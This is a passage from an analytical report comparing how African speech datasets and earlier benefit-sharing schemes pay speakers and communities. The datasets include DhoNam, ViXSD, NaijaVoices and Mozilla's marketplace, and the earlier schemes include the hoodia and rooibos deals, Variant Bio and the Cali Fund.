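| AfriVoices-KE (five Kenyan languages) | 3,005 | 4,677 | 2,000 shillings (about $16) per accepted hour | Free with credit | None, and none owed |
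| Swivuriso (seven South African languages) | About 3,000 | 2,353 | Varied by language, no figure | Free with credit | None, and none owed |
| WAXAL (more than 20 African languages) | More than 11,000 | No figure available | By the picture in Ghana, no figure | Free with credit | None, and none owed |

Of the six projects, only AfriVoices-KE appears to have a published rate for speakers. If Wanzare and colleagues paid it for every hour in the dataset, speakers received about 6 million shillings ($46,000) in total. The average speaker contributed about 39 minutes and would have received roughly $10.

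The hourly rate also covers more than an hour of work. In pilot trials, an hour of raw audio contained about 350 read sentences, while an hour of accepted speech required 800 to 1,000. If those figures held, a speaker reading from a script had to record for two to three hours to earn $16, or about $6 to $7 per hour of recording. Wanzare and colleagues write that all their rates were above Kenya's minimum wage.

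Transcribers earned 5,000 shillings per hour of speech, more than the speakers did, although an hour of speech usually takes several hours to transcribe. For Maasai and Somali, recruitment coordinators received 700 shillings for each speaker who completed the required hour, about a third of what the speaker earned. Willing speakers were hard to find, partly because many expected cash as soon as they finished recording and doubted that the money would arrive.

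Swivuriso's isiZulu speakers averaged about an hour of accepted audio each, and its Xitsonga speakers two and a half. Marivate and colleagues varied pay by language to suit each group's needs but do not give the amounts, so it is unclear whether Xitsonga speakers earned more for recording more.

WAXAL is the largest of the six. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* reports nearly 2 million recordings in 21 languages. Other accounts give 27 languages, perhaps because the collection has grown.

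### Nobody has asked to use the Dholuo recordings

DhoNam is the main test of the NOODL licence. Tarkowski found in April 2026 that no other dataset used it. DhoNam's 59 speakers recorded 26,091 sentences in October and November 2025, an average of 52 minutes per speaker. Seven reviewers checked the recordings.

Before that, Maseno University had invited Dholuo speakers, linguists, lawyers and AI researchers to a workshop on licensing. The community was to help create a new licence, according to the university's event page, *Common Voice*. The project instead used NOODL, an existing licence. Tarkowski writes that the people who made the dataset chose it themselves, but the dataset's page says only that community representatives "helped determine" the licence. Omino, who co-wrote NOODL, led the workshop, so participants were hearing about licences from someone with a stake in one of them,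 although she may have presented the alternatives fairly.

DhoNam's terms give the speakers some control on paper by forbidding anyone from cloning or imitating their voices. Tita (2026) reports in *Africa's Creative Work Is Training AI. Who Makes the Terms Count?* that the speakers set this condition. However, the dataset's page lists training text-to-speech systems among the intended uses, which somewhat undermines the condition because such systems usually learn to sound like the people who recorded their training data.

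In October 2026 Tita asked Lilian Wanzare, who directs the Maseno centre that made DhoNam, whether anyone had sought permission for a particular use. She replied that people had downloaded the dataset but "no one has come back to us". A company from a rich country would have to ask the university what benefit to provide before using the dataset, so her answer suggests that ten months after its release, DhoNam had brought the Dholuo community no benefit under the licence. It does not prove that anyone broke the terms, because a developer in Kenya needs no further permission and an American who downloads the files may never use them.

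### The isiXhosa dataset and its 893 hours

ViXSD is much smaller. Eight speakers made its 395 recordings, mostly on their own laptops, by reading aloud articles from a government magazine. The project found them partly through networks of recording and transcription contractors, so some may have been experienced freelancers, who would be better able to judge an offer than someone recording for the first time.

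Rajab and colleagues explain that African companies may use the data commercially without paying. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country. A company that operates elsewhere also qualifies if its largest shareholding is African. A Nairobi start-up with American investors would therefore pay nothing. An American company's subsidiary might also avoid the fee if it could argue that its headquarters was in Johannesburg.

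The licence fees assumed in the projection are too small for the dataset to reach 893 hours within a year. Over the four quarters they bring in 3, 3.6, 4.32 and 5.18 percent of the dataset's original cost, about 16.1 percent in total, which pays for only 1.6 extra hours.

Paying for 893 hours would take roughly 548 times as much income. Even if income rose by 20 percent every month instead of every quarter, it would pay for only about four hours.

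The projection may rest on an assumption that Rajab and colleagues do not state. For example, the starting income of 1 percent a month could be the fee from each customer, not the total, but then the dataset would need an average of about 548 paying customers. New recordings might also cost less than the first ten hours, which included setup costs, but they would hardly cost 548 times less. There could also be a simple mistake, since Rajab and colleagues describe the increase from 10 hours to 893 as about 50-fold, when it is 89-fold.

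The target is more plausible than the calculation. If recording cost as much as in AfriVoices-KE, and the transcribers' rate there applied to each hour of audio, speakers and transcribers would cost about $48,000 for 883 hours, before management, checking and software. A large technology company could easily afford that. ViXSD would need only one such customer, but there appears to be no public record of any.

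### NaijaVoices and commercial agreements

The NaijaVoices dataset is large enough to interest companies that want to sell products in Nigeria. Researchers can use it for free, while commercial users need an agreement that directs support back to the language communities, according to *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data*. Gloria Emezue, who leads research at Lanfrica, the organisation behind the dataset, calls this approach "data farming", as opposed to mining. Users must register on the download page in the tier that matches their purpose, which gives the project a record of who might owe support.

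CIPIT's *Whose Words, Whose Rights?* reports that Chris Emezue of NaijaVoices described the data as co-owned by the community at a July 2025 workshop. Co-ownership could mean a vote on each sale, a legal share of the proceeds or only a promise of consultation. Neither account explains which, or gives a price, a buyer or an amount any community has received. Companies often keep the terms of such agreements confidential, so an undisclosed agreement may exist.

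The same model covers at least one much smaller dataset. NaijaVoices' *Future-proofing Gbagyi* (2025) offers just under eight hours of speech in Gbagyi, another Nigerian language, for non-commercial use, with separate terms for companies. Negotiating a contract costs roughly the same for eight hours of speech as for 1,800, so the fee might not cover the legal costs unless a company particularly wants Gbagyi.

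### Free datasets from the same people

The datasets with benefit-sharing terms compete with much larger free ones, some made by the same researchers. Wanzare directs the centre that made DhoNam and is first author of the AfriVoices-KE paper. AfriVoices-KE includes 723 hours of Dholuo, about 14 times as much as DhoNam, and its licence lets any company use it for free. Swivuriso, also free for companies to use, contains 504 hours of isiXhosa, 50 times as much as ViXSD. Swivuriso's first author, Vukosi Marivate, co-founded Lelapa AI and co-wrote the Esethu paper. Okorie, who co-wrote NOODL, is also a Swivuriso author.

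A foreign company that wants data in either language therefore has little reason to pay for the smaller dataset, and neither DhoNam nor ViXSD claims an advantage over the free alternative. This is probably a bigger obstacle to raising money than any weakness in the licences' wording.

Recording hundreds of hours costs far more than a pilot, and funders usually have views on licensing, so it would be unfair to accuse these researchers of inconsistency. Marivate and colleagues say they chose an open licence out of a desire for openness, but they also write that it shows the "shortcomings of standard licenses" for African data. They do not report whether the Gates Foundation or Meta required an open licence. At the July 2025 workshop, Marivate argued that funders who insist on openness can make projects harder to sustain, while funders there worried that community licences would be difficult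 to scale and would create bureaucracy.

The free datasets may still serve speakers better if several companies use them to build competing tools, which might keep prices down. Rajab and colleagues recall a team that created more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, with English translations, but could not release them because no suitable African licence existed. This protected speakers from exploitation, but developers could not use the sentences, so speakers were also left without better software.

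### Mozilla's marketplace

The Mozilla Foundation has tried to make selling data easier with Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where dataset owners can give their data away, restrict its use or charge for it. Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025) reported at the launch that owners set the price and keep all of it, while buyers pay Mozilla an extra 5 percent.

Mozilla Foundation's launch announcement, *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created* (2025), promised that communities could sell their datasets on the platform. But Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025), updated two weeks later, told providers that Mozilla did not "currently facilitate payments". The compensation system was still "forthcoming" in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026).

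Paid datasets became available on the Mozilla Data Collective on 30 July 2026, for verified organisations only, according to Pangeanic, a language-technology company that was among the first sellers. Pangeanic names five other early providers but does not mention a sale. *Mozilla Data Collective*, an unsigned catalogue entry on datalicenses.pages.dev, counted more than 470 datasets on the platform in April 2026 and noted that there was no reliable public figure for transactions. There appears to be no such figure for the months since July either. By the end of November, the marketplace had been open to paying customers for only four months, a short time for a company to find a dataset, negotiate and get approval to buy it.

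The platform can run for a while without much income from its 5 percent fee. The Mozilla Foundation has committed $10 million to it, which equals the fee on $200 million of sales.

The people Mozilla calls contributors may not be the speakers. Mozilla contracts with the data provider, which may be a university, a company or an individual. The provider has to confirm that it has all the necessary consents and treated participants fairly. The 2025 terms did not require providers to pass on any of the price, and left them to pursue buyers who broke a licence. Speakers therefore receive the full fee only if they own the dataset or have their own agreement with its owner.

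Kiito Shilongo, a technology policy fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, told a summit in Abuja in November 2025 that communities could benefit from applications and insights based on their data as well as from money, according to TechCabal's *Delve into AI*. Mozilla's earlier research on paying people for data found that payment could build trust but might also reduce privacy to a financial transaction.

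### Where $10,000 would go

There is no known sale to examine, so suppose an American company is willing to pay $10,000 to use a speech dataset in a voice assistant.

With AfriVoices-KE, Swivuriso or WAXAL, the company keeps the $10,000. The speakers have only what they earned for recording, and the universities have their grants, publications and reputation. Everyone who speaks the language, including people who recorded nothing, might benefit from the voice assistant if the company offers it in their country at a price they can afford.

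Under Esethu, the whole amount pays for new recordings. At the Kenyan rates, it would buy about 186 hours of speech, with roughly $2,900 going to speakers and $7,100 to transcribers, before overheads. The eight original speakers would get nothing unless the project hired them again. The isiXhosa community might not benefit directly either, because the commercial agreement that Rajab and colleagues reproduce lets the parties spend the money on another African language.

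Under NOODL, who benefits depends on what the provider asks for. If Maseno University chose $10,000 worth of computing time, its researchers would benefit first. They could use it to write more papers or to build a free Dholuo dictation app, which would help Dholuo speakers in general. NaijaVoices promises support for the language communities but has not published a formula, so outsiders cannot calculate what those communities would receive.

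On Mozilla Data Collective, the company would pay $10,500, with $10,000 going to the provider and $500 to Mozilla. The provider could keep its part, spend it on a shared service for the community or divide it among the speakers. If Maseno University sold DhoNam in this way and had promised its speakers a joint share of 20 percent, each of the 59 would receive about $34, a small sum but about twice what AfriVoices-KE paid for an accepted hour of speech. The university would need a signed split sheet, a separate promise to pay and working phone numbers for all 59 speakers.

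## Benefit-sharing schemes that have already run

No African speech project is known to have made a sale, but benefit-sharing schemes for plants and human DNA have a longer record. South Africa's San people signed their first benefit-sharing contract in 2003, and some later schemes have published how much money they received. The best-documented payment is about 12 million rand for one year, from a levy on rooibos tea. A United Nations fund had received $7,085 by October 2026, although its designers had spoken of a billion dollars a year.

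### Hoodia and the drug that never came

Hoodia is a southern African succulent that suppresses hunger and thirst. The Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a South African research institute, held a patent on these properties and licensed it to companies that hoped to develop a product. The San already knew about the plant, and in 2003 the CSIR agreed to share its income from the patent with them.

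The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) sets out the terms in *Leveraging Economic Growth through Benefit Sharing*. The San would get 8 percent of the CSIR's milestone payments, which a licensee makes when a product passes technical targets during development, and 6 percent of its royalties once the product was on sale. WIPO estimated the milestone payments at $1 million to $1.5 million. If that was the CSIR's total, the San's share would be only $80,000 to $120,000. Their lawyer, Roger Chennells, expected about 12 million rand ($1.6 million) within three or four years, so WIPO's estimate may refer to the San's share alone.

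*The Rooibos Benefit Sharing Agreement* (Schroeder, Chennells and colleagues, 2019) reports that some milestone money reached the San's trust, but doesn't give the amount. No product ever went on sale, and both Pfizer and Unilever handed their licences back to the CSIR. Because there were no sales, the San's 6 percent share paid them nothing, although nobody had broken the contract.

Even a commercially successful product might not have earned the San much. Public Eye's *The SAN CSIR ABS Agreement*, a critique from a Swiss campaign group, puts their share at 0.03 to 1.2 percent of net product sales, or $30,000 to $1.2 million on sales of $100 million. The San also promised not to contest the patent or make a competing agreement, so they could not look for another partner if the CSIR's licensees lost interest.

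Two later agreements depended less on a new drug. In 2007 South African hoodia growers agreed to pay the San 24 rand per kilogram of dried plant (*San finally reap rands from hoodia*, Farmer's Weekly, 2007). The growers owed payment once officials issued the certificate required for export, which gave the officials a record of each shipment.

The other agreement, from 2008, covers Zembrin, an extract of the sceletium plant that companies sell for anxiety and stress in six countries. The maker pays 5 percent of sales into a San trust, and another 1 percent for using a San logo. The San share the proceeds equally with two communities in Namaqualand that had given the developer an important lead, so they keep 3 percent of sales, including the logo fee. Schroeder and colleagues report no sales figures, so the income is unknown.

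### The levy on rooibos

Rooibos had been on sale for about 150 years when the South African San Council claimed a share of the trade in 2010. The council argued that the industry had grown from knowledge that San and Khoi people passed to European settlers in the eighteenth century. Tea companies replied that the biodiversity convention dated only from 1992 and that they were selling a plant, not researching one. South African law is broader than the Nagoya Protocol because it covers commercial use of an unchanged plant if the use is based on traditional knowledge, however old.

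The law also gave the companies a practical reason to settle. They feared they would not get a licence to operate without a benefit-sharing agreement, according to the University of Cape Town's *San and Khoi claim benefits from rooibos*. The San had far fewer resources for the negotiations. Their council could afford one or two staff, and their lawyer did most of the work for free. The two sides needed nine years and a mediator to reach the agreement they signed in March 2019.

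The rooibos levy is 1.5 percent of the farm-gate price, which is what processors pay farmers for unprocessed rooibos. Processors pay the levy once a year to the environment ministry, which passes half to a San trust and half to a Khoi trust. All rooibos goes through a processor before anyone exports it or packs it as tea, and Sowetan's *San, Khoi-Khoi communities get R12m from rooibos tea industry* (2022) counts only ten processors in the scheme. The ministry can therefore collect the levy from ten companies without finding out whether the rooibos was used in tea or face cream.

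### One year's levy

The first payment gave each trust R6,138,961.25, according to the South African Government. The other figures follow from it.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Paid to the two trusts together | R12,277,922.50 |
| Farm-gate purchases this implies (divide by 0.015) | About R819 million |
| Price per kilogram, if processors bought 15,000 tons | About R55 |
| Levy per kilogram | About 82 cents |
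| San trust's half, divided among all 111,000 San | About R55 each |

The implied purchases are well above the R500 million a year that Schroeder and colleagues give as the whole industry's income. Their figure may have been old, or prices may have risen. Engineering News' *Landmark deal to give Khoi and San benefit-sharing levy in Rooibos* had estimated the levy at R9 million a year, implying purchases of R600 million, and warned that it would change with the price and the harvest. The trusts gained from this variation in the first year, but they would receive less when prices or harvests were poor.

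Dividing the money among individuals would have achieved little, because each person would have received R55, or about $3. The 111,000 San also live in several countries, mainly Botswana, Namibia and South Africa, and the trust may concentrate on those in South Africa.

Although the tea was already on sale and the levy applied from January 2019, the minister announced the first payment only in July 2022, when the San and Khoi councils were still deciding how to distribute it. Companies had paid R12.3 million and the trusts had received it, but this is not evidence that any household had benefited. The sum covers only the first year, so it may not be the total paid to date.

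### Who counts as a contributor to rooibos

The two councils avoided one dispute by agreeing in 2012 to divide any benefits equally, long before they knew the rate. San leaders knew that a similar negotiation with Maya communities in Mexico had collapsed over who represented whom.

Small-scale farmers in the Cederberg mountains, where all rooibos grows, had a different complaint. Many descend from the early Khoi, and apartheid laws had discriminated against most of the farmers. Rooibos brings in an estimated 75 percent of income in some of their towns. Wynberg, quoted by Schroeder and colleagues, argues that the tea's success also depended on local people who came much later. In the 1920s Tryntjie Swarts found where rooibos seed collects in the wild, which allowed the industry to expand. In 1968 Annekie Theron noticed that the tea soothed her allergic baby, and demand rose sharply.

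The farmers elected representatives to the Khoi delegation, and the final agreement requires the Khoi trust to share its half with them "equitably", a term open to much dispute. If the farmers had received half of the Khoi money, they would have got about R3.1 million in the first year. Any increase in their share would leave less for other Khoi communities but would not affect the San trust's half.

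Schroeder and colleagues include Chennells and representatives of the communities that negotiated the deal, so they are not neutral. Writing in 2019, before any levy had reached the trusts, they called the agreement a major achievement but admitted that distributing the money might be the hardest part. The San trust's rules require a yearly audit and forbid paying its trustees, which should make misuse easier to detect.

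### Genomics companies and their promises

In the Sanger dispute, benefit-sharing came up only after whistleblowers complained. Variant Bio, a Seattle company that looks for drug targets in the DNA of understudied populations, offered it much earlier. It set up a benefit-sharing programme in 2020, according to Fierce Biotech's *Novo Nordisk and Variant set out to find new metabolic treatments*. Its partners include Māori and Pacific communities, whose position resembles that of many African donors.

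Variant Bio promises to donate 4 percent of each year's net revenue to organisations that serve the communities it works with, according to its *Affordable Medicines Pledge and Long-Term Benefit-Sharing Pledge*. Its *Benefit-Sharing Programs* adds 4 percent of the company's equity value. Medical Brief reports that communities would receive the equity part only if the company were sold or went public.

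Four percent of revenue is more generous than the HUGO committee's 1 to 3 percent of profit, because a young drug company may have revenue for years before it makes any profit. Taking the share from the whole company's revenue also avoids the difficult question of whose genome led to which drug. The pledge on affordable medicines does require some tracing, since it covers the communities whose participation led to a discovery. The company says only that it "will aim" to offer them an affordable price.

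Variant Bio has already provided some benefits that do not depend on it ever selling a drug. It returned its findings to communities, and in French Polynesia its research encouraged wider access to a gout medicine. Doctors had worried that the medicine could cause a fatal reaction seen in some Asian populations, but the company found that local people were not at higher risk.

The larger sums depend on deals such as Variant Bio's $50 million collaboration with the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, announced in January 2025. ASCP's *Variant Bio To Share Revenues With Indigenous Communities That Offered Genetic Data* (2025) reports that communities in nine countries or territories were to receive a portion. If the whole $50 million became net revenue, 4 percent would be $2 million, or about $222,000 per country or territory. The actual amount could be much lower, because the headline value of a drug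 deal often includes payments that depend on later success.

54gene, which later failed, was founded in Lagos in 2019 to make African DNA part of drug research, and recruited participants through 17 Nigerian hospitals, according to Today Africa. The company said its biobank held more than 130,000 patient samples, TechCabal reported in *Inside 54gene’s series of debacles*. The main benefit it offered Nigerians was the prospect of medicines that would suit them better.

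54gene ran out of money and began winding down in July 2023. TechCabal's *After raising $45m in two years, 54gene is shutting down* (2023) reported that the company was looking for buyers for its assets, including the biobank. The editorial in which Yakubu and colleagues found few documented successes of benefit-sharing came out on the same day, and one of its authors was affiliated with 54gene.

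In 2025 a Nigerian court blocked the sale of 54gene's assets after the company's founder, Abasi Ene-Obong, accused investors of wrongdoing. In TechCabal's *Nigerian court blocks sale of 54gene’s assets, as founder claims investor wrongdoing* (2025), Ene-Obong says the company should be accountable to every study participant. One investor, Adjuvant Capital, says it wants to keep the biobank safe and available for the benefit of Nigeria. Both sides appeal to the public interest in a dispute over control of the company, but neither statement gives participants a payment or a vote.

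A company that closes has no future revenue to share. A buyer might still make money from its samples but may not be bound by the company's promises, because it did not make them. Contributors are better protected if the consent form and the contract with the hospital specify what happens on closure, for instance that the samples go to a public institution or that any buyer must take over the benefit-sharing terms. They also lose less if some of the benefit arrives early. Variant Bio pays its short-term funds once it has all the samples, so communities that had already spent the money would not lose it if the company went bankrupt.

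### The Cali Fund

Scientists publish the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes in free online databases, and companies use them to develop medicines, cosmetics and crops. A company may compare thousands of sequences from dozens of countries, so a contract with each provider would be impractical. Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity instead created a common fund through the decision *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024). The fund opened in February 2025.

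Companies that use public sequence data should pay 1 percent of their profits or 0.1 percent of their revenue if they exceed two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. For example, an AI company that designs proteins from this data and has $200 million in revenue and $30 million in profit would owe $300,000 based on profit or $200,000 based on revenue. It would presumably choose to pay the $200,000.

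The decision lists sectors that may benefit from the data:

- pharmaceuticals, food supplements and cosmetics
- animal and plant breeding, and biotechnology
- laboratory equipment for sequencing
- information and technical services related to the data, including AI

Universities and public databases do not have to pay. At least half of the money should support Indigenous peoples and local communities, although national law and circumstances can affect this.

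By 20 October 2026, three companies had paid a total of $7,085 into the UN biodiversity fund, AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Prozomix gave $5,000, E-BIOM $1,085 and TierraViva AI $1,000. Two others had pledged $3,571. At the fund's contribution rate, a single company with $7.1 million in revenue would owe as much as all three had paid, although companies that small are not expected to contribute.

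The earliest contribution to the fund is weak evidence that the rules persuade companies. TierraViva AI (2025), which made it, wrote that it was below the threshold and was paying to show its commitment. Its head, Paul Oldham, had taken part in the early research for the fund, according to Devex's *The problem with zombie funds*.

Payment into the fund is voluntary. Governments are invited to encourage it, but a policy adviser at the charity Plant-for-the-Planet told AFP that no country had passed or was discussing a law to do so. A company that pays takes on a cost that its non-paying rivals avoid. Companies also want to know how the fund will spend their money, and whether each country will accept its certificates as proof that they have paid. The pharmaceutical industry's international federation argues that the fund overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how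 companies use the data.

The fund does not have to trace which sequence led to which product, but someone still has to establish that a company uses sequence data at all. The International Planning Committee for Food Sovereignty (2024) objects that negotiators removed a clause requiring companies to show that they do not use such data. A seed company can therefore deny using it, and the fund cannot easily check. African and Latin American countries had wanted a binding system.

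Running the Cali Fund has already cost more than it has raised. The fund's *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report* (2026) says that the fund lacked the resources to set up a permanent secretariat in 2025, so staff on partial loan from the convention's secretariat did the work. Germany, Norway, the United Kingdom and the European Union have helped pay for the fund's activities.

Member countries discussed the fund again in Armenia in October 2026. The president of the talks proposed a draft decision, which the Convention on Biological Diversity published under the same title as the 2024 decision. The draft kept the two rates and included a request for views on what "direct and indirect use" of the data means, although countries had agreed to charge for that use almost two years earlier. It would allow early payouts only if the fund reached $150 million, more than 21,000 times what it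 had received. Indigenous peoples and local communities would then get $75 million, nine-tenths of it for those in developing countries. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reported that countries approved all the major texts, though the wording may have changed before approval.

A company that uses only human genomes owes the fund nothing, because the convention's members have excluded human genetic resources. The Nama, as an Indigenous people, could in principle receive money for conserving plants, but not for the DNA their members gave to Stellenbosch University.

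### Contract or levy

A contract is tied to a particular product or company, while a levy applies to everyone in a trade. The table compares the schemes by what must happen before anyone gets paid.

| Scheme | Rate | What must happen first | Money known to have arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoodia contract, 2003 | 8% of CSIR's milestones, 6% of its royalties | For milestones, a product passes technical targets during development; for royalties, it goes on sale | Some milestone payments, no figure |
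| Hoodia growers, 2007 | R24 per kilogram | A member exports dried hoodia | No figure available |
| Zembrin contract, 2008 | 5% of sales, plus 1% for the logo | The maker sells the extract | No figure available |
| Rooibos levy, 2019 | 1.5% of the farm-gate price | Processors buy the harvest | R12.3 million for the first year |
| Variant Bio pledge, 2020 | 4% of net revenue, 4% of equity | The company earns revenue, or is sold or listed | No figure available |
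| Cali Fund, 2025 | 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue | A company decides to pay | $7,085 |

With a contract, each side knows its partner and can enforce the agreement in court. But the San had to rely on the CSIR's licensees to develop hoodia, and a contract for data requires someone to trace the data into a finished product. A levy removes most of that work, though it also charges some companies that gained little from the resource.

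The rooibos scheme raised far more than the Cali Fund, mainly because its companies feared losing their permits and ten processors handled the crop. The rate mattered much less, since even a 10 percent levy can raise nothing if nobody has to pay it.

A speech levy modelled on the rooibos levy would raise little money, because rooibos processors buy a new harvest every year, whereas a project records a speech dataset once and companies can copy it indefinitely. AfriVoices-KE paid its 4,677 speakers about $46,000 in total. If that is treated as the "farm-gate price", a 1.5 percent levy would bring in a single payment of about $690, or 15 cents per speaker. A company that downloads the dataset for free would owe no levy, since the levy is a percentage of the price.

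The levy would have to fall on finished products instead, such as the revenue of voice services sold in Kenya. Unlike the Cali Fund, Kenya could compel companies with customers and offices there to pay. But it would have to decide whether a general-purpose assistant that understands some Dholuo counts as a Dholuo product. Companies might also raise their prices or drop the language, especially if it has few speakers.

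San and Khoi people receive rooibos money because of what their ancestors knew about the plant, and most of them have never grown it. This is a useful precedent for paying a whole language community, including people who recorded nothing, but a poor one for paying those who recorded themselves reading sentences aloud, because their claim rests on their own work.

Health data are even less like rooibos because they come from people, whose consent may be needed. A rooibos processor that has paid the levy has met its obligation, but a company that has paid into a health fund would still need a lawful basis for using a patient's records, and a patient who objects may want the company to stop, not to pay. Blood samples are somewhat closer to the plant trade because they physically cross borders, so a government can require a permit for each shipment, as Sierra Leone does, and make benefit-sharing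 a condition of the permit. That checkpoint no longer applies once a laboratory has turned the sample into a data file.
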